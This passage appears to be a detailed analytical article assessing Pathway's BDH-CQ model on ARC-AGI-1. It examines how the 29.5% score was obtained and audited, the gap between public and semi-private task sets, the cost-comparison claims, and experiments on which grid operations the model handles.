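Many successful ARC solvers work differently. They train on the demonstrations of the very task they are about to solve, which means repeating a step like this one many times:

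```
θ  ←  θ − η ∇_θ [ L(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f_θ(x_K), y_K) ]
```

Here *f_θ*(*x₁*) is the solver's current answer to the first demonstration, *y₁* is the correct output, and *L* measures how far apart they are. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which the total error grows fastest, and the solver moves its parameters a small distance *η* in the opposite direction. This adapts the parameters to this one puzzle before the solver attempts the query. According to ARC Prize, the top scores in its 2024 and 2025 competitions came from combining this kind of adaptation with augmentation, which makes extra examples by rotating or recolouring the grids.

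Two small recursive solvers that resemble BDH-CQ in other ways, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model, include the demonstrations from the evaluation tasks in their training data. They learn a separate list of numbers to identify each puzzle. They have no such list for a new puzzle, so they must be trained again before they can attempt it. BDH-CQ doesn't use these identifiers, and Engdahl and colleagues state that it wasn't trained on any demonstrations from the evaluation tasks. It can attempt a new puzzle without further training.

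The drawback is that BDH-CQ can only use its demonstrations to steer what its fixed parameters can already do, whereas a solver that adjusts its parameters can, within limits, acquire an operation it lacked. Engdahl and colleagues' term for the model's behaviour, a "demonstration-conditioned operator schema", suggests this limit too. The demonstrations select a reusable visual operation and fill in details such as which colour to use. This is still learning from examples, but it is narrower than inventing an operation from nothing.

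The model also doesn't seem to retain what it learns from a puzzle. When outside testers submitted all 419 test inputs of the public evaluation set a second time, the system returned identical answers. If earlier puzzles had left traces in its memory, at least a few answers would probably have changed. Pathway's longer-term aim is a model that accumulates experience, but BDH-CQ as tested starts afresh with each task.

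### From one answer to two

The four equations produce one grid for each puzzle, but the system returns up to two ranked candidates, so the second has to come from outside the equations. Engdahl and colleagues say that, besides the network, the complete system includes input transformations, candidate construction and ranking, but they say almost nothing about how these other parts work.

HRM uses a common method, described in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It attempts many altered versions of each task, for example rotated or flipped, then reverses the alteration in each answer and takes a majority vote. Turning 0520fde7 on its side makes the grey column a grey row but leaves the rule unchanged, so a solver that has understood the rule should give the same answer once its output is turned back. Suppose a system tried the puzzle in all eight possible rotations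 and reflections. If five attempts gave the correct grid, two added a stray red cell and one came out blank, the system would submit the correct grid first and the one with the stray cell second.

BDH-CQ may or may not do this, but its behaviour suggests that it has some way of gauging its confidence in an answer. The testers also ran it on ConceptARC, a collection of 160 ARC-like tasks, sorted by concept, with three test inputs each. In one run, the system returned only one candidate for 75 of the 480 inputs, and all 75 were correct. It gave a second candidate for another 259 inputs even though its first was correct, so it can't simply have stopped whenever its first answer was right. Checking whether several attempts agree would produce such a pattern, though so would other methods.

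Two runs on ConceptARC provide a second clue. Both used the same grids, but in one the testers replaced the descriptive task names with meaningless labels and mixed the concepts within each batch. The number of correct outputs stayed the same, but 38 of the 480 first candidates and 204 of the complete ranked lists changed. The four equations do not depend on a puzzle's name or on the other puzzles in its batch. Engdahl and colleagues suggest that the context of the request, the time of the call or "an internal search path" may be responsible. Tiny rounding differences between batches could also change a close decision. Whatever the cause, something outside the published equations helps determine the answer, and the 29.5% is the score of the whole system. There is no public score for the network alone, with one pass over an unaltered puzzle.

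### The training data

Pathway trained the model on ARC-style puzzles only. The named sources are all public:

| Source | What it is |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 training set | The benchmark's own practice tasks |
| RE-ARC (Hodel, 2024) | Examples generated by a program |
| ARC-GEN100K (Moffitt, 2025) | Also generated by a program, in imitation of ARC tasks |
| ARC-Heavy (Li and colleagues, 2025) | Tasks from a study that combined two approaches to ARC |
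| ConceptARC (Moskvichev and colleagues, 2023) | ARC-like tasks grouped by concept |

Pathway added its own examples to these, which it has not released, and used further augmentations to increase variety. Engdahl and colleagues don't specify which alterations they used, but changing colours and orientations can greatly enlarge a small collection. Task 0520fde7, for example, uses four of the ten colours, counting empty as one. Those four can be reassigned in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways, each with eight orientations, which makes 40,320 versions of a single puzzle.

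A training example has the same form as a test. The model reads some demonstrations into its memory and then predicts the output for a further input, and training adjusts *θ* to bring the prediction closer to the correct grid. Because the training puzzles have many different rules, memorising the answer to any one of them helps little, and the model does better by learning a general way to get information out of demonstrations. The slow learning of *θ* thus prepares the fast learning in *S*. How much the model infers rules rather than recognising familiar ones depends on how closely the test puzzles resemble the training puzzles.

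BDH-CQ was probably trained on puzzle 0520fde7, perhaps in thousands of versions, because the puzzle belongs to the ARC-AGI-1 training set. It would therefore be worthless as a test. ConceptARC appears both in the training mixture and among the tests, so unless Pathway held some of its tasks back, the model's results there partly reflect training on the same tasks. Engdahl and colleagues caution that ConceptARC is not a fresh benchmark.

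### What Pathway has not published

Engdahl and colleagues do not disclose BDH-CQ's dimensions, exact update rules, implementation or full training recipe, which they describe as proprietary.

| Undisclosed | What an outsider cannot establish |
|---|---|
| The sizes of *S* and *H* | Whether the memory is smaller than a Transformer's would be, and how much it can hold |
| The functions *U*, *E*, *F* and *G* | How closely BDH-CQ follows the published BDH, and whether the 2025 findings about sparse activity and single synapses apply to it |
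| The number of revisions, *R* | How much computation goes into an answer at each effort level, and how much each revision contributes |
| The input transformations and the method of constructing and ranking candidates | How much of the score comes from the network and how much from combining several attempts |
| The private examples, the augmentations and the proportions of the mixture | How closely the training puzzles resemble the evaluation puzzles |
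| The training settings, length and total computing power | What the model cost to develop, and whether a different network would do as well with the same training |

The last row is the most damaging because a low price per task can come from either an efficient design or expensive preparation that the price leaves out. AWS says that Pathway trained its models on machines with H200 chips, which NVIDIA makes for large AI systems, but not how many it used or for how long.

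The public code does not fill these gaps. Pathway offers a reference implementation of the original BDH with a minimal training example, and a note in the company's repository warns that this baseline is not the internal version that solved the Sudokus. A detailed reader critique of 18 August, on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Engdahl and colleagues, rates the work's reproducibility at one star out of five. The critic argues that without the training details nobody can tell whether the result comes from the architecture or the training budget. That is correct. (The critic also asks whether reading a demonstration might change the parameters, and there the paper is clear that it does not.)

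Companies often keep such details private, and someone who only wants to buy cheap puzzle-solving has little reason to mind. Pathway invites people who want to validate the result to test the system through an API, which lets them submit puzzles and receive answers without seeing the model. Testers can check the score this way, but the claim that the design explains the score is harder to check from outside, because they cannot remove the recurrent memory, reduce *R* to one, or replace the network with a Transformer trained on the same data.

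## How the 29.5% score was obtained and checked

Pathway ran BDH-CQ on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and compared its grids with the published solutions. Some tasks have more than one query, so there are 419 queries in all, and the system solves a task only if it gets every one of that task's queries right. Engdahl and colleagues report these totals:

| | First answer only | Either of two answers |
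|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, of 400 | 97 (24.25%) | 118 (29.5%) |
| Queries solved, of 419 | 108 (25.8%) | 130 (31.0%) |

Pathway's first web page about the model, *Introducing BDH-CQ*, gives the score as 29.4%. No whole number of tasks out of 400 gives that percentage, since 117 is 29.25% and 118 is 29.5%. Pathway has not explained the figure, but it differs from 29.5% by less than one task.

A score on 400 tasks is partly luck, because another 400 of the same kind might have suited the model better or worse. Engdahl and colleagues therefore give a 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a percentage:

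```
 p + z²/2n  ±  z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )
──────────────────────────────────────────
                1 + z²/n
```

Here *p* is the observed score (0.295), *n* is the number of tasks (400) and *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The resulting interval runs from 25.2% to 34.2%. Roughly, a model whose true success rate on such tasks lay anywhere in that range could easily have solved 118 of these 400. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so it would be just as narrow if the model had been trained on the test tasks.

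The top of the range happens to match the 34.2% that GPT-5.6 Luna scored at its low setting. Luna's score is even less certain because it comes from a smaller set of tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that ARC Prize added 100 semi-private tasks to the benchmark in mid-2024 to verify closed models. The same formula gives a range of about 26% to 44% for a score of 34.2% on 100 tasks. Even if the two sets were equally hard, the 4.7-point gap between the scores would be too small to show which system is better.

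The two scores may also follow slightly different rules. No whole number of tasks out of 100 makes 34.2%, so ARC Prize apparently gives partial credit when a model solves only some of a task's queries. Partial credit would raise BDH-CQ's score from 29.5% to 31% at most. Its 118 solved tasks account for at least 118 of its 130 correct queries, so at most 12 are in partly solved tasks, and each of those queries would add half a task or less.

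### Public and semi-private tasks

The difference between the two sets matters more. The public evaluation tasks and their solutions are on GitHub, where companies collect training data for language models. Chollet and colleagues explain that ARC Prize reports state-of-the-art scores only on its semi-private and private sets, to reduce the risk that a system has seen the tasks or that its developers have fitted it to them. Pathway took Luna's 34.2% from ARC Prize's leaderboard. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models for that leaderboard.

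Scores can change a great deal from one set to the other. In 2024, in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, the organisation published results for five systems on both:

| System | Public | Semi-private | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program-writing method | 42% | 43% | 102% |
| icecuber, winner of the 2020 competition | 39% | 17% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 67% |
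| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 56% |

If BDH-CQ kept the same shares of its score as the five systems from 2024 did, it would score between 13% and 30% on the semi-private tasks. Those systems are too few and too unlike BDH-CQ for a proper forecast, but four of the five lost at least a third of their score.

ARC Prize did not know the reason and listed four possibilities: the sets are small, models may have seen the public tasks in training, developers may have fitted their systems to the public examples, and the public tasks may simply be easier. BDH-CQ is less exposed to the second of these than a chatbot is, because Pathway trained it on puzzles and not on text from the web. But icecuber, a hand-coded search program with no web training at all, lost the most. (Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write and refine many Python programs for each task,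 and his method lost nothing.)

The Decoder reports that Poetiq, a company that builds ARC solvers out of other companies' language models, found that many of these models did significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. The Decoder gives training on the public tasks as the likely cause. Luna (Low) would therefore probably score above 34.2% on the tasks that BDH-CQ faced, while BDH-CQ would probably score below 29.5% on Luna's. ARC Prize concedes that some semi-private tasks may have leaked through the companies it tests, which could have raised Luna's score slightly. The real gap is still probably wider than the 4.7 points in Pathway's press release.

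A comparison on the public set alone would avoid the problem. One candidate is Poetiq's system, built on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which the company says solved more than 40% of the public tasks for under a cent each.

### The two audits and Kaiser's replication

Three people besides Pathway's staff have reproduced the score. Two of them, Remigiusz Kinas of Bielik AI and Richard Zhong of New York University, co-wrote the BDH-CQ paper, which describes their work as an independent black-box audit. In a black-box test, the tester sends puzzles to the running system and sees only the grids it returns. Kinas and Zhong followed a documented protocol and had no access to the model's weights (its parameters).

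Engdahl and colleagues cite one report by Kinas and one by Zhong. Kinas's report, *Auditable Black-Box Evaluation of a Non-Transformer ARC Reasoning Service* (protocol BDH-ARC-BBX-001), covers ARC-AGI-1 and ConceptARC. Zhong's is *What kinds of ARC problems does BDH-CQ solve, and which does it fail?* On its first web page, Pathway described Kinas's report as public and linked from the paper. The paper's reference list has both titles but no links, and neither report appears to be available online. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the paper's summary of the audits, and it is unclear who submitted the puzzles, when they did so, and how the auditors handled failed requests.

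Neither auditor works for Pathway, which adds some credibility to the audit. But as co-authors they share credit for the result, and readers would normally expect an independent auditor to publish separately. The August critique on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Engdahl and colleagues accepts that the audit reproduced the score but raises the same concern.

The third person is Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the Transformer paper, who says in the press release that he "replicated their ARC-AGI-1 results" himself. XYZ describes his replication and Zhong's as independent. Kaiser is well qualified to judge the result, but Pathway lists him among its "investors and advisors", so he has an interest in the company's success. He has not published an account of what he did, so "replicated" could mean that he sent the 400 tasks to Pathway's system, ran the model on his own machines, or trained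 a new model from Pathway's recipe and got a similar score. Training a new model would be strong evidence that the method works, but sending tasks to Pathway's system would add little to the audits.

The audits establish that a working system returns these grids and that Pathway counted the correct ones properly. The ConceptARC run with disguised task names suggests that the system does not rely on clues in the names.

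Further reruns would add little, because the system returns the same answers when it receives the same ARC-AGI-1 requests. That is reassuring about reliability, but if three people each submitted the same 400 tasks and each found 118 correct, the range would still be 25% to 34%. Narrowing it would require new tasks. Zhong and Kinas's work included a hand-made set of puzzles, which is potentially more informative than the rerun.

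No one can confirm from the returned grids alone that the model has 150 million parameters or that it reasons without writing text. The evidence for both is Pathway's own description.

### What a rerun cannot rule out

Engdahl and colleagues state that they used no demonstrations from the evaluation tasks in training. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but an outsider cannot check it without the training data. Even if it is true, the public tasks could have influenced the model in less direct ways.

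The choice of private training puzzles could inflate the score. If a developer noticed that the model kept failing evaluation tasks about symmetry and wrote a thousand practice puzzles on symmetry, the score would rise without a single evaluation task entering the training data. Some of the improvement would be genuine, but the score would overstate how well the model copes with unfamiliar rules, because it would have practised for this test in particular.

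Another is checkpoint selection. During training, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and later choose one to use. If they choose by score on the public evaluation tasks, the chosen checkpoint's score will partly reflect luck. For example, if ten checkpoints would each solve 27% of such tasks in the long run, each should solve about 108 out of 400, give or take 9. If their results were independent, the best of the ten would solve about 122 on average, or 30%, even though it was no better than the others.

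In practice the effect would be smaller, since versions of one model tend to solve the same tasks. For example, at a lower effort setting BDH-CQ solved 111 tasks, 105 of which were among the 118 it solved at the standard setting. Still, such selection tends to raise a score. Researchers normally avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. Pathway has not disclosed which tasks it used to choose. Engdahl and colleagues acknowledge that, for ConceptARC, the rerun with disguised names cannot rule out exposure through training or checkpoint selection. A rerun on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks cannot rule out such exposure either.

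The score itself is some evidence that the model did not memorise the answers. A network with 150 million parameters could easily store a few hundred small grids, so one trained directly on the solutions should score far above 29.5%.

Engdahl and colleagues also tested BDH-CQ on 400 generated tasks, which they calibrated to resemble the public set in measured properties. It solved 149 of them, or 37.2%. A model that depended on having seen the public tasks should do worse on new ones, but BDH-CQ did better. However, the generated tasks may be easier. The measured properties were superficial, such as grid size and the number of colours and objects. Even grid size, the most informative of them, barely predicts which public tasks BDH-CQ solves, so two sets can match on all these properties and still differ in difficulty. The generated tasks may also be closer to the model's training puzzles,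 many of which also came from programs. The 37.2% score therefore makes simple memorisation unlikely, but it isn't a substitute for a score on the semi-private set.

### Why ARC Prize has not verified the score

As of late November 2026, ARC Prize's table of tested models had no result for BDH-CQ, though it included other models from as recently as 20 November. BDH-CQ was also missing from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where outside developers post their own results. Pathway would find it hard to get the model tested under the current rules, so the missing results do not mean that it failed a test.

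ARC Prize chooses which systems to verify, mainly through two routes. A commercial model qualifies only if its API brings in more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with so many paying customers has to make its model useful in general and can't simply tune it to a benchmark. The rule is meant to keep out systems like Pathway's puzzle solver, which has no such customers. The rule also protects the tasks, since any API that receives them could leak them.

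The other route is for open-source work. Developers must publish everything needed to run the system, including the code and weights, and package it so that ARC Prize can start it with one click and the run finishes within 12 hours. ARC Prize then runs it on the semi-private tasks and compares the result with the public score. For ARC-AGI-1, it accepts a new score if the two are within 10 percentage points.

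That margin is generous for a low-scoring system. BDH-CQ could fall from 29.5% to 19.5%, losing a third of its score, and still pass. Claude 3.5's drop from 21% to 14% would also have passed, but icecuber's drop from 39% to 17% would not.

The Community Leaderboard has lighter requirements. ARC Prize briefly reviews each submission and does not normally verify the score, but it does ask for systems that are general-purpose and reproducible. The general-purpose requirement may not be a serious obstacle, since the leaderboard includes the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, two small networks trained for puzzles. Reproducibility is harder to achieve with a proprietary model.

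At Pathway's figure of $0.0007 per task, running all 100 semi-private tasks would cost seven cents, well under ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run. But to qualify as open source, Pathway would have to publish the model and code, which it has so far kept secret.

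## How the "11 times cheaper" figure is calculated

Pathway computed its cost per task from the time the model spends on a chip. Engdahl and colleagues report that BDH-CQ needs about 0.85 seconds on one H200 for each task, and they assume that the chip costs $3 an hour:

```
0.85 s × $3 / 3,600 s  =  $0.00071 per task
```

They give the result as $0.00070, presumably because 0.85 is itself rounded. For Luna (Low), they took the $0.040 per task that ARC Prize reported in July 2026. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, but ARC Prize's data did not yet reflect this on 6 August, so Pathway made the adjustment itself:

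```
Before the cut    $0.040 / $0.0007  =  57
After the cut     $0.008 / $0.0007  =  11
```

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms the price cut and gives Luna's new price as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those rates, for example, $0.008 would pay for 4,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens.

Luna (Low) also solves slightly more tasks than BDH-CQ. Dividing each model's cost by its score gives about $0.0024 per solved task for BDH-CQ and $0.023 for Luna (Low), so Luna costs about 10 times as much by this measure.

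### Hardware time and retail prices

The ratio compares a retail price with a computing cost. ARC Prize uses public retail rates for commercial models, whatever it costs the provider to run them. That is sensible for a leaderboard, since customers pay those rates and outsiders can't see the provider's accounts. But a retail rate normally covers idle chips, staff, research and profit as well as computation, whereas Pathway's $0.0007 covers only the rent of a chip while it is working on a puzzle.

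Pathway discloses the difference in its press release. A critic on the Hugging Face page for the paper by Engdahl and colleagues objects to the comparison because of this difference. Live Science describes the 11-fold gap as one in "relative token costs", which is wrong for BDH-CQ because its cost is calculated without tokens.

OpenAI's price cut lowered the ratio from 57 to 11 without any change to BDH-CQ. OpenAI attributes its lower prices to greater efficiency but quantifies only some of the gains. Rewriting kernels, the low-level programs that run on its chips, helped reduce serving costs by 20%, and other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. If both gains apply to Luna and combine, they lower its cost by about 30%, well short of the 80% price cut.

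OpenAI may have made further savings that it did not quantify, but competition is another likely reason for the price cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that customers care much more about price than before and that cheap Chinese models are putting pressure on OpenAI. To the extent that OpenAI gave up profit, the earlier ratio of 57 reflected its pricing and not its model's architecture. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the $0.008 is profit. If OpenAI now sells Luna at a loss, the ratio of 11 understates BDH-CQ's advantage in computation.

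### Chip prices and idle time

Three dollars an hour is a low price for renting an H200. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* lists July prices of $3.49 at Hyperbolic, about $4.39 at RunPod and about $6.31 at CoreWeave. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* lists $10.00 to $10.60 at the largest cloud companies and $4.59 at Jarvislabs, or $2.29 for spot capacity, which is cheaper because the provider can usually take it back at short notice. Both companies rent out chips and benefit from making competitors look expensive, but even their own standard prices are above $3. A large customer could probably negotiate a discount.

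The cost also depends on how busy the chip is. If a chip costs *p* dollars an hour and spends a share *u* of its rented time on puzzles, then

```
cost per task  =  0.85 × p / (3,600 × u)
```

The table gives the price of Luna (Low), $0.008, as a multiple of this cost:

| Chip price per hour | Always busy | Busy half the time | Busy a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.29 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
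| $3.00 (Pathway's assumption) | 11.3 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| $3.49 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| $4.59 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| $6.31 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| $10.00 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Pathway's figure therefore depends on cheap chip rental and a constant supply of puzzles. At 0.85 seconds each, one H200 can process about 100,000 puzzles a day, for a rent of $72. A customer with only 1,000 puzzles a day would pay the same $72 for a dedicated chip, or 7.2 cents per puzzle, nine times the price of Luna (Low). The two options cost the same at 9,000 puzzles a day. With Luna, the customer pays only for tokens, and OpenAI bears the cost of idle chips.

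*Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) describes a similar problem. A firm tried to save money by renting four chips for $13,200 a month, about $4.50 an hour each, but could not beat the list price of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model it was testing. A retail price can be lower than the cost of running a model oneself, even though it includes the provider's margin, because a provider with many customers can keep its chips busier than most of those customers could.

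On the other hand, BDH-CQ may not need an H200. At two bytes each, its 150 million parameters take up 0.3 gigabytes, and the chip has 141. Whether a cheaper chip would do depends on how much of the H200's speed the system uses, which Engdahl and colleagues don't report. A rough calculation suggests that 0.85 seconds is a long time for such a small model:

```
One token through 150 million parameters     about 3 × 10⁸ operations
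The largest puzzles, 6,300 tokens            about 2 × 10¹² operations
An H200 at full speed for 0.85 seconds       about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations
```

The chip could therefore run even the largest three-demonstration puzzles through the parameters about 400 times. Either BDH-CQ repeats its computation hundreds of times, by revising its workspace and perhaps by trying altered versions of each puzzle, or it leaves much of the chip's speed unused. In the second case, better software or a cheaper chip could bring the cost below $0.0007.

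### A second cost for the same score

The BDH-CQ paper also gives a higher cost per task for what seems to be the same result. In a comparison of two effort settings, Engdahl and colleagues report $0.00265246 at the STANDARD setting and $0.00088399 at the MIN setting. STANDARD solved 118 of the 400 public tasks, the same number as in the headline result, and the appendix lists the headline score under STANDARD effort.

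| | Cost per task | Implied H200 time at $3 an hour | Tasks solved | Price of Luna (Low) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | $0.00070 | 0.85 s | 118 | 11 |
| STANDARD | $0.00265 | 3.2 s | 118 | 3 |
| MIN | $0.00088 | 1.1 s | 111 | 9 |

The two costs for 118 solved tasks differ by a factor of 3.8. At the higher cost, BDH-CQ is about 3 times cheaper than Luna (Low), rather than 11 times. MIN solves fewer tasks but still costs more than the headline figure.

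Engdahl and colleagues do not explain the difference, and Pathway's web page and press release give only the lower cost. The audit reports by Kinas and Zhong might explain it, but the paper doesn't link to either, although Pathway describes the audit report as public. The critic on Hugging Face calls the cost calculation transparent and doesn't mention the second figure.

The difference is more plausibly due to how Pathway ran the system than to a higher chip price or to counting queries instead of tasks. Chips work more efficiently on many inputs at once, so 0.85 seconds could be the time per task in a large batch, and 3.2 seconds the time when the deployed service handles requests in smaller groups. Pathway could also have made the software faster between the two measurements. For a higher chip price to explain the difference, an H200 would have to cost $11.23 an hour, so that 0.85 seconds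 cost $0.00265. According to Jarvislabs, even the largest cloud companies charge less than that. Counting queries instead of tasks would change the cost by only about 5%, since the 400 tasks contain 419 queries.

If the figures come from different ways of running the system, the higher one may be closer to what a customer would experience. At Jarvislabs' standard price of $4.59 an hour, 3.2 seconds would cost about $0.0041, roughly half the price of Luna (Low), not counting idle time. Until Pathway explains the discrepancy, 11 is better read as the top of a range from 3 to 11.

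### What more effort buys

Comparing MIN and STANDARD also helps show whether extra computation is worth the money. STANDARD cost three times as much and solved seven more tasks. It solved 13 tasks that MIN missed, and MIN solved 6 that STANDARD missed. If the two were equally good, each of these 19 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time by McNemar's test, which Engdahl and colleagues use. The difference could easily be luck. Even if it is real, the gain is expensive, because running all 400 tasks at STANDARD costs an extra $0.71, or about 10 cents per additional task solved, compared with an average of 0.3 cents per solved task at MIN.

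A separate experiment gave a more favourable result. Engdahl and colleagues trained a model with varying amounts of latent reasoning, so that a user could choose the amount when running it, and tested three levels:

| Effort | Score (pass@2) | Tasks solved, of 400 | Cost saved relative to HIGH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 21% | 84 | 22% |
| MEDIUM | 27% | 108 | 11% |
| HIGH | 29.5% | 118 | 0% |

Going from LOW to HIGH raises the cost by 28% and the number of solved tasks by 40%, so each solved task costs less at HIGH. The increase from 21% to 29.5% of tasks solved is unlikely to be due to chance. It is the best evidence in the paper that the latent reasoning helps solve tasks, because the network is the same at all three levels.

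The returns diminish, however. Moving from LOW to MEDIUM adds 24 solved tasks, while the equally expensive step from MEDIUM to HIGH adds 10. Engdahl and colleagues call the benefit of both steps "evident", but the second gain is not much larger than the gain of seven tasks that they consider statistically unresolved. They also don't report which tasks each level solved in this experiment.

LOW costs 78% as much as HIGH, so much of the cost may come from work that does not depend on the effort level, such as reading the demonstrations or preparing and ranking candidates. Pathway has not disclosed the number of revisions, so nobody outside the company can predict what doubling it would achieve.

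The two experiments are hard to reconcile. MIN cuts the cost by two thirds and loses less than two percentage points, while LOW cuts it by less than a quarter and loses 8.5 points. If STANDARD and HIGH are the same setting, as their identical scores suggest, then MIN scores slightly higher than MEDIUM (27.75% against 27%) at well under half the cost. MIN probably saves money in a different way from LOW and MEDIUM, perhaps by trying fewer altered versions of each puzzle, but Engdahl and colleagues do not say how the two sets of levels are related.

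### What the frontier claim covers

Pathway's claim of a record on the cost-accuracy frontier is narrower than the 11-fold ratio and easier to defend. It means only that no other system on the chart scored at least 29.5% for $0.0007 or less. Before BDH-CQ, the cheap end of the frontier ran from Qwen3 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 11% at $0.0025, to Luna (Low), with 34.2% at $0.008. At $0.0007, BDH-CQ beats Qwen3 235B on both score and cost. At $0.00265, it would cost slightly more than Qwen3 235B but still be on the frontier, because Luna (Low), the next system with a higher score, costs three times as much.

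BDH-CQ's place at the cheap end of the frontier is impressive because it scores nearly three times as high as the system previously there, although the two scores come from different task sets. Low cost alone is enough to put a system on the frontier, since even a program that returned blank grids at no cost would be on it with a score of 0%.

The claim also covers only the systems on the chart. Most of these are general-purpose models, whose developers had little reason to aim for 30% on ARC-AGI-1 at a fraction of a cent. The Decoder reports the cost of Poetiq's cheap solver only as "less than a cent", which is too vague to compare with BDH-CQ's cost.

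Pathway hopes the low cost will leave room to make the model larger. By the headline figure, a larger BDH-CQ could cost 11 times as much per task before it reached the price of Luna (Low). At that price, it would have to score more than 34.2% to stay on the frontier. Luna users can already pay for more reasoning to get a better score. On the same chart, Luna scores about 56% at its medium setting and 77% at high. No published BDH-CQ setting scores above 29.5%.

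The chart leaves out training costs for every system. ARC Prize's rules for outside submissions don't limit how much computing power or money developers spend on training beforehand. Luna's price may include some of its training cost, since a company that sells a model must recover that money, but Pathway's $0.0007 includes none. If training BDH-CQ cost $100,000, a number chosen only for illustration, it would take about 14 million puzzles to recover the money at a saving of $0.0073 per task compared with Luna (Low).

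The chart also doesn't show what else each system can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the model accepts text and images and can take in up to 922,000 tokens at once. It can also use tools and carry out tasks with several steps. BDH-CQ, as published, turns coloured grids into other coloured grids. A company with millions of similar puzzles to solve would have no use for Luna's other abilities, and a cheap specialised model could be the better purchase. Most customers have more varied work, so the price per ARC puzzle is a poor guide to what either model is worth to them.

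## What the model can and cannot do

The ARC-AGI-1 score gives little idea of which operations BDH-CQ handles well, because a single task may mix several. To find out, Engdahl and colleagues generated simpler puzzles, most of which get harder in one respect at a time. They made the main series after they finished training the model, so it cannot have seen those puzzles before. It was probably trained on similar operations, though, since extending lines and copying shapes are common in ARC-style puzzles. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of how far the model can extend a familiar operation than of whether it can learn an entirely new one.

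### Colour codes and repeated steps

One experiment tests the memory directly. Each puzzle has its own colour code, for instance blue to red, red to green and green to blue. The demonstrations show the code, and the model has to apply it to two new sequences of colours. The codes ranged from two to eight colours, and BDH-CQ's first answer was right for all 96 outputs. There are 40,320 ways to recode eight colours, so a guess at a code of that size would be unlikely to be right.

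Linear attention is well suited to this task, which is a larger version of the earlier example of blue turning into red. Eight pairs is far below the lowest capacity estimate for the smallest published BDH model, so if BDH-CQ's memory is similar, the test did not come close to filling it.

In four other experiments, the test inputs went beyond anything in the demonstrations. Each puzzle had three demonstrations and two test inputs, and a program computed the correct outputs.

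| Operation | Range in the demonstrations | Range in the tests | Correct outputs (either of two answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend a coloured cell to the edge of the grid | 1 to 3 cells | 2 to 8 cells | 48 of 48 |
| Copy a shape to every grey marker | 1 or 2 copies | 1 to 4 copies | 48 of 48 |
| Put the colours of bars in order, from shortest to tallest | 2 to 4 bars | Up to 8 bars | Nearly all up to 5 bars, then 29 of 36 at six, 8 of 24 at seven and 1 of 24 at eight |
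| Recolour only the cells inside every one of several nested frames | 1 to 3 frames | Up to 5 frames | Nearly all up to 4 frames, then 29 of 36 at five |

The model never failed at the first two operations, so the experiment did not find its limits on them. In both, a harder puzzle only requires repeating the same small step more times. Extending a line by eight cells requires no more knowledge than extending it by three, and the model doesn't have to track how the parts relate to one another. By contrast, sorting bars requires comparing each bar with the others, and finding the innermost region requires tracking all the frames at once.

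### Where ordering and nesting break down

The model fails at ordering and nesting in different ways. When it had to order eight bars, 21 of its 24 output grids had the wrong size, so it was constructing the whole answer incorrectly. With five nested frames, all 36 grids had the right size and, on average, more than 99.9% of their cells were correct. A typical error was a single wrong decision about what lay inside a frame.

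Engdahl and colleagues then tested whether the model was unable to solve the harder puzzles or only needed to see a harder example. They gave it the same 24 test inputs twice, first with demonstrations that stopped at three or four bars or frames, then with demonstrations that included one as hard as the test.

| Correct outputs, of 24 | Easier demonstrations only | With one demonstration as hard as the test |
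|---|---|---|
| Eight bars, first answer | 0 | 12 |
| Eight bars, either answer | 0 | 13 |
| Five frames, first answer | 15 | 16 |
| Five frames, either answer | 19 | 24 |

The researchers conclude that the model struggles with nesting largely because it fails to go deeper than the demonstrations do. The evidence for this is weaker than the perfect score of 24 makes it seem. If the extra demonstration made no difference, a gain of five outputs with no losses would have a probability of about 6% under McNemar's test, and the number of correct first answers rose by only one. With the harder demonstration, the correct grid was always among the two candidates, but the system ranked it second in a third of cases.

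For ordering, the effect is too large to be luck. An extra demonstration was enough to solve half of the puzzles, and it changes only what the model has in its memory, unless the system also allots more revisions. This suggests that the model wasn't failing only because it ran out of revisions, though sorting eight bars presumably takes more steps than sorting four. Engdahl and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to a limit on carrying out the operation. They could have tested this by running the same puzzles at different effort levels, but they report no such run.

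Extra examples can make an even bigger difference to other small models. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) trained VARC, an 18-million-parameter Transformer, on three examples of each of 1,600 puzzles, and it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24 examples of each, it got 77.4%. VARC learns from the examples by adjusting its parameters, so it is only loosely comparable to BDH-CQ. But for both models, a low score can result from having too few examples to establish the rule, as well as from limited ability to solve the puzzles.

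### Combining two operations

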